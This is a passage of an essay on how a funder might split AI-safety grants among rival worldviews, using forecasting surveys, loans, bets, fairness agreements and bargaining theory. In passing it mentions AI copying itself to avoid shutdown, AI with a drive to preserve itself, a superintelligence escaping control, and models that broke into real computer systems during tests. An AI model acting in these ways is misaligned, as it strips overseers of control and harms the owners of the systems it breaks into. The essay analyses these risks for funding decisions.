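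Time seems to have narrowed the disagreement between experts and superforecasters more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed both groups and members of the public since 2025. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. Panelists don't debate, but they answer some questions more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months,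 perhaps because both groups were watching the same fast progress. But the question was about AI's importance, and people can agree that AI will matter enormously while disagreeing about whether it will kill anyone.

### Events that would separate the views

Events may settle the dispute if argument doesn't. The 2023 project's participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate events. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each participant's estimate of the risk would be if it didn't happen.

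The table gives medians for some of these events. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the figures in each row don't all come from one person.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
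| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The evaluators' finding was among the events that would do most to bring the sides together. It would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the typical worried participant's estimate would still be 24 percentage points higher.

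Both groups would learn a lot from seeing people they trust change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such people would be responding to surprising new evidence. This influence also means that members of a camp may not have formed their views independently, so a funder that counts each member separately could give the camp too much weight.

Impressive achievements, on the other hand, would settle very little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Those experts disagreed about how fast AI would progress, but the 2023 forecasts in the last row of the table suggest that solving such a problem would, on its own, hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger,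 and that it would have made the worried group slightly less worried.

Near-term events are more informative about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher AI benchmark scores for the next year. People with shorter and longer timelines could have made more similar predictions, since someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think the last obstacles to human-level AI will take decades.

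The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. A funder that wanted to weight the two groups by their records would have had no clear reason to favour either.

### Two camps or a spectrum?

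The 2023 project seems to show two camps because the researchers chose people who would disagree. They recruited sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and worried people whom they expected to put it above 10%, which left almost nobody from the middle. Even so, the least worried member of the worried group finished at 2.4%, much closer to the most worried sceptic, at 2%, than to the worried group's median of 20%.

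Field didn't select people for disagreeing, but still describes two worldviews. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, and people with this view tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The evidence for two worldviews is that people's answers to these statements correlate, but they would also correlate if views lay on a single spectrum from relaxed to alarmed.

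The totals suggest a spectrum, or at least a lot of mixing. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These statements belong to opposite camps, but at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. Respondents also weren't split into two equal camps at the extremes. If half had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2 on the five-point scale, but it was 1.19. Milder camps could still produce that figure.

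Field emailed 1,090 people for the survey, and about 10% responded. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so the sharp contrast between them and everyone else may partly reflect the views of one social circle.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which used a larger panel, reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. The tendency of specialists to expect faster progress than superforecasters has also weakened. In 2022 superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years later than specialists did. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

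Similar forecasts can also rest on different reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar numbers, but their written reasons revealed deep disagreements. A funder looking only at the numbers might group together people who would make very different grants.

Surveys are an even worse guide to how much weight a view deserves. In 2023, the median estimate among 1,321 AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on almost the same question, asked of the audience at a Harvard event before it began. People who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and the surveys also differed in other ways, such as the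 two years of AI progress between them. But a foundation's staff and advisers are self-selected too.

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI "catastrophe" can be hard to compare. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. The two panels probably had different events in mind. A funder that took both results at face value might create two budgets for what is mostly a difference in wording.

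### Could two or three budgets represent these people?

These studies disagree most about the size of the risk, but that is a poor reason to divide AI safety money. Suppose one project would remove a tenth of the risk and another would remove a twentieth. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect the projects to reduce it by 2 and 1 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 0.12% would expect reductions of 0.012 and 0.006 points. Both people would fund the first project. Their disagreement matters a great deal when a funder chooses between AI and malaria, but it changes the ranking of AI projects only if they also disagree about where the danger comes from.

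The 2023 participants disagreed to some extent about which events mattered most. For the worried group, these tended to concern alignment research, while for the sceptics they tended to involve lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Sceptics with their own budget might therefore spend it on testing for dangerous abilities or on defences against engineered diseases.

Timelines form a continuum, so dividing them into any small number of budgets would be arbitrary. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These are forecasts of the panel's opinion, which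 may lag behind the technology. The typical expert is thus unsure between short and long timelines and doesn't belong wholly to either camp.

A funder might accept those probabilities and create one budget for dates up to 2039 and another for later dates. The early budget would then get 50% of the money under equal shares and 25% under weighting by credence. If the funder split the later period into three budgets, equal shares would cut the early budget to 25%, while weighting by credence would leave it unchanged. A funder has particularly good reason to avoid equal shares when views form a continuum, because it decides how many views there are.

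None of these surveys asked people to allocate a grant budget, which would be the most direct way to test whether separate budgets fit their views. A funder could ask 30 researchers to divide $10 million among the same 15 proposals. If most answers followed two or three patterns, the funder could give each pattern its own budget, sized by credence. If the answers varied smoothly, it would do better to keep a single budget and ask the researchers about the proposals on which they differed most.

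## What do fixed budgets waste, and can trades between views repair it?

A funder can set sensible budgets and still waste money if it keeps them fixed while opportunities change. Nuño Sempere, then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, made this criticism in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). He imagined a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year and argued that it could achieve more in every cause by moving money between them.

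Suppose a foundation gives two teams $50 million a year each. Team A works on farm animal welfare and team B on AI risk, so they measure good in different units. A team's marginal grants are the last ones it can afford. In year one, each million dollars of marginal grants produces 1 of A's units if A spends it, or 4 of B's units if B does. In year two, it produces 4 of A's units or 1 of B's. Team A lends B $10 million in year one, and B repays it in year two.

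| Team | Year one | Year two | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loses 10 × 1 = 10 units | Gains 10 × 4 = 40 units | 30 units better off |
| B | Gains 10 × 4 = 40 units | Loses 10 × 1 = 10 units | 30 units better off |

The loan is a Pareto improvement, meaning it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. A foundation that keeps both budgets at $50 million gives up that gain.

Fixed budgets also imply inconsistent values. In year one the foundation spends its last million for A on 1 unit of good when the same money would have bought 4 units for B, so it acts as though one of A's units were worth at least four of B's. In year two it acts as though one of B's units were worth at least four of A's, although it hasn't changed its mind about animals or AI.

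With real grants, a funder can only work out a range for the exchange rate. In Sempere's example, a funder chooses a grant that yields 10 units in one cause over a same-sized grant that yields 2 in another, and chooses 3 units in the second cause over 5 in the first. A unit in the first cause must then be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. If the next year's choices imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one, the funder has missed a Pareto improvement.

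Fixed budgets do have some benefits. Open Philanthropy explained in its 2018 update that stable budgets help specialist staff plan and save the organisation from comparing every grant with its options in all other causes. It also preferred to change budgets gradually, over several years. Getting these benefits means accepting some of the waste that Sempere described.

### Saving, lending and distrust

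One commenter on the essay replied that the problem comes from fixing the yearly amounts, not from having several worldviews. A foundation with only one team would waste money in the same way if it spent $50 million every year regardless of the opportunities available. In the example, A could keep $10 million in year one and spend it in year two. B could spend $10 million of its second-year budget early, if the foundation advanced the money. Each team would gain its 30 units without trading with the other.

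Open Philanthropy's separate benchmarks allowed for some of this, because staff could save a bucket's money for a better year. Sempere instead took the benchmarks as a sign that the organisation had the problem he described. But if each team moves its own money between years until its marginal grants yield the same every year, the implied exchange rate between the teams stays constant. Loans between teams are then useful mainly when one of them can't spend its future budget early.

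Sempere expected that finding Pareto improvements would require better comparisons between causes. He thought people could already estimate results fairly well in global health, but only very crudely in speculative work on the long-term future. He accepted that the extra research might cost more than it gained, but he doubted this for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars, since he put the cost below $10 million. A simple loan needs less research than he suggested, because each team only has to compare its own grants in different years. But the teams still have to predict next year's opportunities, and their predictions may be wrong.

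The lender also has to trust the borrower. Suppose the AI team reports every year that the danger has grown, borrows another $10 million, and promises to repay when it becomes less alarmed. After five years, the animal team has lent $50 million, which would have produced 50 units of good if its marginal grants yield 1 unit per million, and it may never be repaid. The same commenter pointed out that separate budgets are supposed to protect the animal team in case the AI team's worldview is completely wrong. The animal team therefore can't rely on the AI team's account of its opportunities, or assume that the AI team's alarm is as likely to fall as to rise. Coefficient Giving's leaders have become more concerned about short timelines in recent years, so a loan made on these terms in 2018 would probably still be outstanding.

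The AI team could offer better terms by naming events that would make it more or less alarmed, with a date for each. The commenter thought this could work, but that choosing the right events would take a lot of new research and the arrangement would no longer be simple. Someone else objected that if the budgets stay fixed while the danger grows, the foundation gives up more and more safety, by the AI team's estimate, for each extra unit of animal welfare. The commenter agreed this was unappealing but thought every system has unappealing results, and that a funder gets more of them as it moves closer to pure maximisation.

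### Who sets the exchange rate?

Sempere considered trades a "hack". He argued that any exchange rate the teams negotiate between their two kinds of good will be "dangling", because it will depend on arbitrary things such as which team negotiates better or is more stubborn.

The loan shows what he meant, because B doesn't have to repay exactly $10 million. If the yields hold for larger sums, any repayment between $2.5 million and $40 million leaves both teams better off, and neither team's values determine which repayment is right. With a repayment of $3 million, A gains 2 units and B gains 37, while with $39 million, A gains 146 units and B gains 1.

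Sempere thought a funder would probably be happier with the results if it asked itself how much it values each kind of good, then tried to equalise marginal values across causes and years. His critics replied that this assumes the funder already has an answer. A person drawn to several worldviews may find no single best way to combine them, and dividing the money may fairly describe how that person would decide. The critics added that groups with conflicting preferences often vote instead of looking for a common unit of value.

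Another exchange concerned whether budgets should go to causes or to worldviews. If every animal except one koala died, a fixed animal budget would all go to the koala, even if the same money could help huge numbers of people. One reply was that a funder should give budgets to worldviews, not causes. Open Philanthropy's animal-inclusive worldview also values people, so anyone spending its budget would soon switch from helping the koala to helping people.

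The same distinction matters in alignment. Suppose a foundation reserves $30 million for theoretical research but receives good proposals for only $10 million. If it has promised to spend the money on theory, it must fund weak projects or wait. If it has instead given the money to people who think theory is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, they can spend the remaining $20 million on prosaic research, because the experimenters also want to prevent one. Shared goals therefore remove some of the waste without any bargaining.

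### Deals the views would have made

Under a fairness agreement, a worldview with unusually good opportunities gets more money and, unlike with a loan, does not have to repay it. The justification is that all the worldviews would have accepted this arrangement beforehand.

Suppose teams A and B know that one of them will have grants yielding 4 units per million dollars and the other grants yielding 1, but they don't yet know which, and the odds are even. If each team keeps $50 million, it expects 50 × 2.5 = 125 units. If they agree to give all $100 million to the team with the better grants, each has a 50% chance of 400 units and so expects 200. Both should accept the deal, provided that returns don't diminish much.

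Real funders usually set budgets after seeing the opportunities, when the unlucky team has no reason to agree to a trade. The 2018 update suggested enforcing such deals anyway. For example, supporters of the long-termist and near-termist worldviews might once have agreed to move money towards long-termist work if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years turned out to be above some level, and away from it if the risk was below another. A funder that now has a risk estimate can set the budgets as though they had made that agreement.

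Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She imagined three worldviews that each receive a third of the money and then discover that humanity is extremely safe. In her example, the worst threat is asteroids, which have only a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. It would seem unfair for long-termists to keep their third, because they would gladly have given it up in such a safe world for more money in a dangerous one.

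The difficulty is deciding what the parties knew when they made the imaginary deal. A funder can only call an opportunity surprisingly good if it knows what someone should have expected. Cotra wasn't sure, for instance, whether factory farming is larger or smaller than people should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. She considered several possible starting points:

- **The beginnings of organised philanthropy in the 1800s.** Supporters of work on global poverty might have wanted much of their money in the mid-twentieth century, when poverty was worse, and left more of today's money for animals and existential risk.
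- **Around 2010, when GiveWell and Open Philanthropy staff were entering the field.** If they were later surprised by how cheaply they could help hens, the animal-inclusive worldview would get more. This was Cotra's favourite option, though her interviewer found it arbitrary to give such weight to the opinions of a few staff.
- **The beginning of the universe.** Long-termists would have traded away almost all their influence in every smaller universe to have as much as possible in the largest one.

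The last result holds because long-termists value influence in proportion to how much the future could contain. Suppose they start with no upper limit on the size of the universe and give large sizes enough probability that the expected size is infinite. A little more influence over the largest universes is then worth an infinite amount to them, while the influence they give up in smaller ones is worth a finite amount. They would accept this trade wherever the line between small and large universes was, so they would end up with almost no influence in a universe of any particular size, including ours. The argument fails if the expected size is finite.

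Cotra didn't think a funder should cut long-termist budgets to zero for this reason. She suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should follow fairness agreements, and that only part of that quarter should depend on the start of the universe.

She regarded the "outlier opportunities principle" in the 2018 update as an easier version of the same idea. According to this principle, a funder should take a chance to do a huge and unusual amount of good by one worldview's standards if the cost is a modest and ordinary amount of good by another's. The update imagined a funder choosing between campaigns for hens and GiveWell's top charities:

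| Option | Years of human life improved per dollar, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Campaigns for hens, with a chicken counting 0.5% as much as a human | 5 |
| GiveWell's usual top charities | 0.002 |
| An exceptional new treatment for a rare disease | 2 |

A funder using only the blended figures would spend everything on hens. But the new treatment is 1,000 times as good as the other ways of helping people, and it needs only $1 million of the funder's $100 million. According to the update, there is a strong intuitive case for funding it. Cotra compared the worldviews to family members who help when one of them has a surprisingly great need.

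Cotra's interviewer raised the problem of a worldview that sets a low bar for outstanding opportunities. Someone who thinks that helping a single person is fantastically good will see such opportunities everywhere. Cotra answered that the funder should decide which worldviews to include before it considers any obligations between them.

Both ideas are less useful when the views share a scale. If a theoretical project would cut the probability of catastrophe by far more than anything else the foundation could fund, it will have the highest blended estimate, so the funder doesn't have to imagine an earlier deal. The funder would need the principle only if it distrusted the estimates, and a project can look exceptional just because someone has overestimated it.

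### Other kinds of bargain

Rethink Priorities has examined how spending might end up quite different from a funder's original split between worldviews. The examples below apply some of its categories to alignment.

| Bargain | What the parties agree to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Fund a project that is nobody's favourite | Theorists and experimenters jointly pay for a study that both consider fairly useful |
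| Loan | Let one team spend more now and less later | Experimenters borrow to study a model before its developer withdraws it |
| Bet on a disagreement | Move money according to an event that they consider likely to different degrees | Theorists get more if a standard training method fails on the next generation of models |
| Insurance | Pay a regular amount in return for extra money if things go badly | A small team pays each year for the right to a larger budget in an emergency |
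| Bet on leverage | Give more to whichever team turns out to be able to do more good | Theorists get more if they find an approach that is ready for large-scale work |

Worldviews can also trade by giving up projects that others consider harmful.

A compromise project has to meet a fairly high standard. If two teams with equal budgets pool their money, each dollar a team contributes puts two dollars into the project, so each team must judge it at least half as good as its own favourite, and better than that if returns diminish. Rethink Priorities expected few such projects to satisfy people who focus on animals, people alive today and future generations, because each group cares most about beneficiaries who matter less to the others. People with closely related worldviews should find more of them, probably including theorists and experimenters who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe.

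Rethink Priorities thought bets might be among the most common bargains, because the teams don't have to like any of the same projects. For a bet on leverage, they don't have to disagree about the odds either. But diminishing returns limit how much a team should risk. Cotra's interviewer gave the example of a worldview with a quarter of the budget, whose supporters might achieve only twice as much with the whole budget. They would fear losing their share more than they wanted to increase it, and might oppose further research into how the funder should divide the money.

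Loans and bets also need someone to enforce them. Suppose a team working on catastrophic risks loses a bet about AI progress and owes money to a global health team, just as a dangerous new pandemic begins. The losing team might sincerely believe that fighting the pandemic matters more than keeping its promise. If the teams were independent foundations, the global health team would have little protection against a default. If they belonged to a single foundation, its leaders could transfer the money, but then the bargaining may only be a metaphor for how those leaders decide.

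Rethink Priorities also built a Moral Parliament Tool for comparing ways of combining worldviews. As in Ngo's imaginary parliament, worldviews with more weight have more influence. The tool scores 19 invented charitable projects by each worldview's standards, then divides a budget using a method the user picks. The methods include maximising expected choiceworthiness; approval voting, which favours projects that many worldviews find acceptable; and Nash bargaining, a standard formula for sharing the gains from an agreement.

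A formal procedure prevents one side from winning by being stubborn, but someone still has to choose the procedure, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of delegates. For example, one of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, warns the public about existential threats, hoping to get safety laws passed. It does poorly at the default settings, but if the user makes the benefits of success ten times as large, it does very well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though still not under approval voting. When Rethink Priorities filled the parliament using survey data on the effective altruism community, no single portfolio was clearly best.

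The tool's worldviews differ in values and attitudes to risk but share the same estimates of what each project would achieve. The tool therefore isn't designed for people who want the same result but disagree about which research would produce it.

### When the parties make different predictions

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch asked how a machine should act on behalf of two people whose goals and beliefs differ. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be made better for one person without becoming worse for the other, when each person judges by their own beliefs.

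*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy.

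Critch proved that any Pareto-optimal policy has a particular structure. Each person starts with a weight. Whenever the machine observes something, it multiplies each weight by the probability that person had given to the observation. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted total, using each person's own beliefs to estimate how well the action serves that person's goals. With equal starting weights, the robot's calculation for a red cake is as follows:

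| Action | Alice's value × 0.9 | Bob's value × 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With fixed equal weights, the robot would always cut the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30. Critch showed that no other fixed weights can match the bet, because at least one person would expect less than 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, each observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would never change. This special case is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

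Suppose two views of AI risk start with equal weights. One gives an event an 80% probability, the other gives it 20%, and the event happens. The ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 80 to 20. If a second event with the same probabilities also happens, the ratio becomes 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or about 94 to 6. If budgets follow the weights and total $100 million, two correct predictions could raise a team's budget from $50 million to about $94 million.

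This is the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A funder who began with a 50% credence in each view would also reach 80% and 20% after the first event. But those percentages would describe how likely the funder thinks each view is to be right, whereas the weights in Critch's result describe how much each person's wants count in the machine's decisions. Alice gets more cake because she predicted its colour, even though her prediction doesn't show that she deserves or needs it more.

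The difference disappears if the parties have the same goal. Critch also proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be the best choice for someone who gave each party's combined beliefs and goals a probability equal to that party's starting weight. If the goals are identical, only the beliefs need weighting. So if theorists and experimenters both want to prevent a catastrophe, any efficient agreement between them is a plan that a single funder could choose by blending their estimates and updating in the ordinary way. If they choose budgets that no such funder would choose, whatever its credences, both groups would prefer some other plan.

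The 2023 forecasts about whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 illustrate how this might work. The worried group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If the two groups started with equal weights, such a finding would raise the worried group's weight to 96% and cut the sceptics' to 4%. If 2030 passed without one, the worried group would have 43% and the sceptics 57%. The sceptics would lose far more from being wrong than the worried group would, because their forecast was more confident.

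Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights, and a machine that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal. The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. Critch also warned that people might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. The animal team in the earlier example worried about this kind of misreporting when the AI team asked for a loan.

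### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Both sides may like a bet only because at least one of them is mistaken. This is an example of what Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he argued that such agreement gives an impartial observer no reason to prefer the option too.

In Mongin's main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to bring in many foreign goods and end an old way of life they dislike. The others love that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it. The two groups disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, but these disagreements cancel out. He thought an international organisation shouldn't use this unanimous support as an argument for building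 the bridge.

The tribute *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a two-thirds majority rule, because each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

Budgets can produce the same effect. Suppose the animal team and the AI team have $50 million each and bet $30 million against each other on an election. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each expects to have 0.8 × $80 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $68 million. Together they expect $136 million from a fund of $100 million. A foundation that considers the election a toss-up still expects each team to have $50 million, so in its view the bet adds only risk. The loan at the start differs because it would produce more of both kinds of good if the teams'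 forecasts were correct.

Mongin's argument also helps explain a difficulty in combining preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts economists' proof that when people have different beliefs, a group that follows every unanimous preference and maximises expected value may have to let one member dictate. The paper finds a similar result for more flexible kinds of preference. Mongin considered counting unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind their choice. This restriction avoids the theorem, but it would also disqualify most bets.

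*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who accept the same range of probabilities. It proposes respecting unanimity only among people with the same tastes. That condition is closer to the situation in alignment, where the parties mostly share a goal but differ in their beliefs.

A shared goal changes the result of the bet. Suppose experimenters and theorists have $50 million each, and each million does 1 unit of good if the team spending it is right about alignment and nothing otherwise. The foundation thinks each team is equally likely to be right. With fixed budgets, it gets 50 units in either case. The teams then bet $30 million on whether a certain training method will fail by 2028. The theorists put the chance of failure at 80%, and the experimenters put it at 20%. If the theorists are right about alignment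 and about those odds, they will have $80 million with 80% probability and $20 million otherwise, for an average of 68 units. The same is true of the experimenters if they are right about both. The foundation therefore expects 68 units by its own credences, because the bet tends to move money to the team that is right.

This works only if the event is evidence about the dispute. Critch and Russell mention a bet between Alice and Bob on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. If the theorists won that bet under an agreement of Critch's kind, they would get a larger share of the alignment money, but the foundation would have learned nothing about alignment. The foundation should approve bets on whether training methods fail and refuse bets on trivia, even if both teams want them.

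It should also ask the teams to share their evidence first. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say so only after drawing a white ball and assuming that the other had drawn a black one, so an observer who hears both should conclude that they drew two white balls, an even number. If they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds.

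## What if one view holds that another's projects do harm?

Separate budgets work best when each team thinks the other's projects are, at worst, a waste of money. The $100 million example rests on this assumption, as do the loans and bets between teams. But some people who worry about AI think their rivals' favourite projects would make a disaster more likely. If a foundation gives both sides a budget, it may be paying each to undo the other's work.

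### Resilience or a halt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their policy advice on their forecast of gradual change. They worry most about people using AI for their own ends, such as terrorism, cyberattacks or exploiting workers and customers. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society now to absorb shocks and limit damage. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

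They argue that such limits concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. And a society that relied on keeping a model locked up would have little protection once somebody leaked it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. They want governments to halt its development worldwide. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports in its *Summary* (2026) of a similar draft agreement that about 30 models had already used more than ten times that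 much by 2025. Both drafts would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each side's advice looks dangerous to the other. They write that encouraging open-weight models would help society cope with ordinary AI, but could let a superintelligence escape control if one is possible. Restricting access might contain a superintelligence, but would worsen ordinary risks by concentrating the market. They think a policy compromise is "unlikely to work".

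Much of the dispute is about facts. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear treaties were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no such physical bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. MIRI thinks chips are such a bottleneck, because Nvidia designs most AI chips and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes them using machines that only ASML makes. Both sides expect better algorithms to reduce the hardware a dangerous model needs. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments would have to become steadily more intrusive to enforce a ban, while MIRI would restrict research on the algorithms as well.

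They also disagree about whether resilience would be enough. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If that happened, stronger hospitals and better-defended power grids might not help much.

### Safety research inside AI companies

Even people who fear the same catastrophe can think each other's work does harm. Some think safety researchers at AI companies are making the world safer, while others think those researchers are speeding up a dangerous race.

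Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from his research job at Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

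The next month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a public appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, and that these efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. (He was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and wrote that it lacked time and people.)

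Bengio mostly complains that safety work at the companies achieves too little. A harsher critic could say that this work does harm, because it makes each new model safe enough to sell, and the sales help pay for the next one.

Executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. According to Nolan, they say that more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. The harsher critic could accept this and draw the opposite conclusion, because research that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful, which gives the company a reason to release it sooner.

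The companies also point to what they have changed. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that after their models broke into real computer systems during tests, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). David Robinson, the departing employee in that article, thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. The pauses also didn't stop development. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

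Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes a dilemma many safety researchers feel. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems.

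A foundation faces a similar dilemma when it funds research that companies will use, which includes much prosaic alignment work. Suppose a company's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a grant for better training methods would cut this to 9%. The company would then release the model sooner, and each month of lost preparation would add a third of a percentage point to the risk. If the release comes one month earlier, the grant cuts the risk by two-thirds of a point overall. If it comes six months earlier, the grant raises the risk by one point. Two people who agree about the quality of the research could therefore disagree about whether it does harm, because one expects it to bring the release forward by less than three months and the other expects more.

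### The cost of opposed budgets

Suppose a resilience team and a halt team have $50 million each. Each values its own projects at 1 unit of good per dollar and the other's at −0.5. If both spend freely, each team counts 50 million units of good from its own projects and 25 million units of harm from the other's, for a net gain of 25 million units.

The teams could instead put all $100 million into a shared project. Both would be better off if they valued it at more than 0.25 units per dollar, since at 0.25 it would give each team the same 25 million units as separate budgets. That is half the usual threshold for a compromise project. If each team valued the other's projects at −1, separate budgets would leave both with nothing, and they should prefer any shared project that both value above zero. Below −1, both would rather leave the money unspent than split it into separate budgets.

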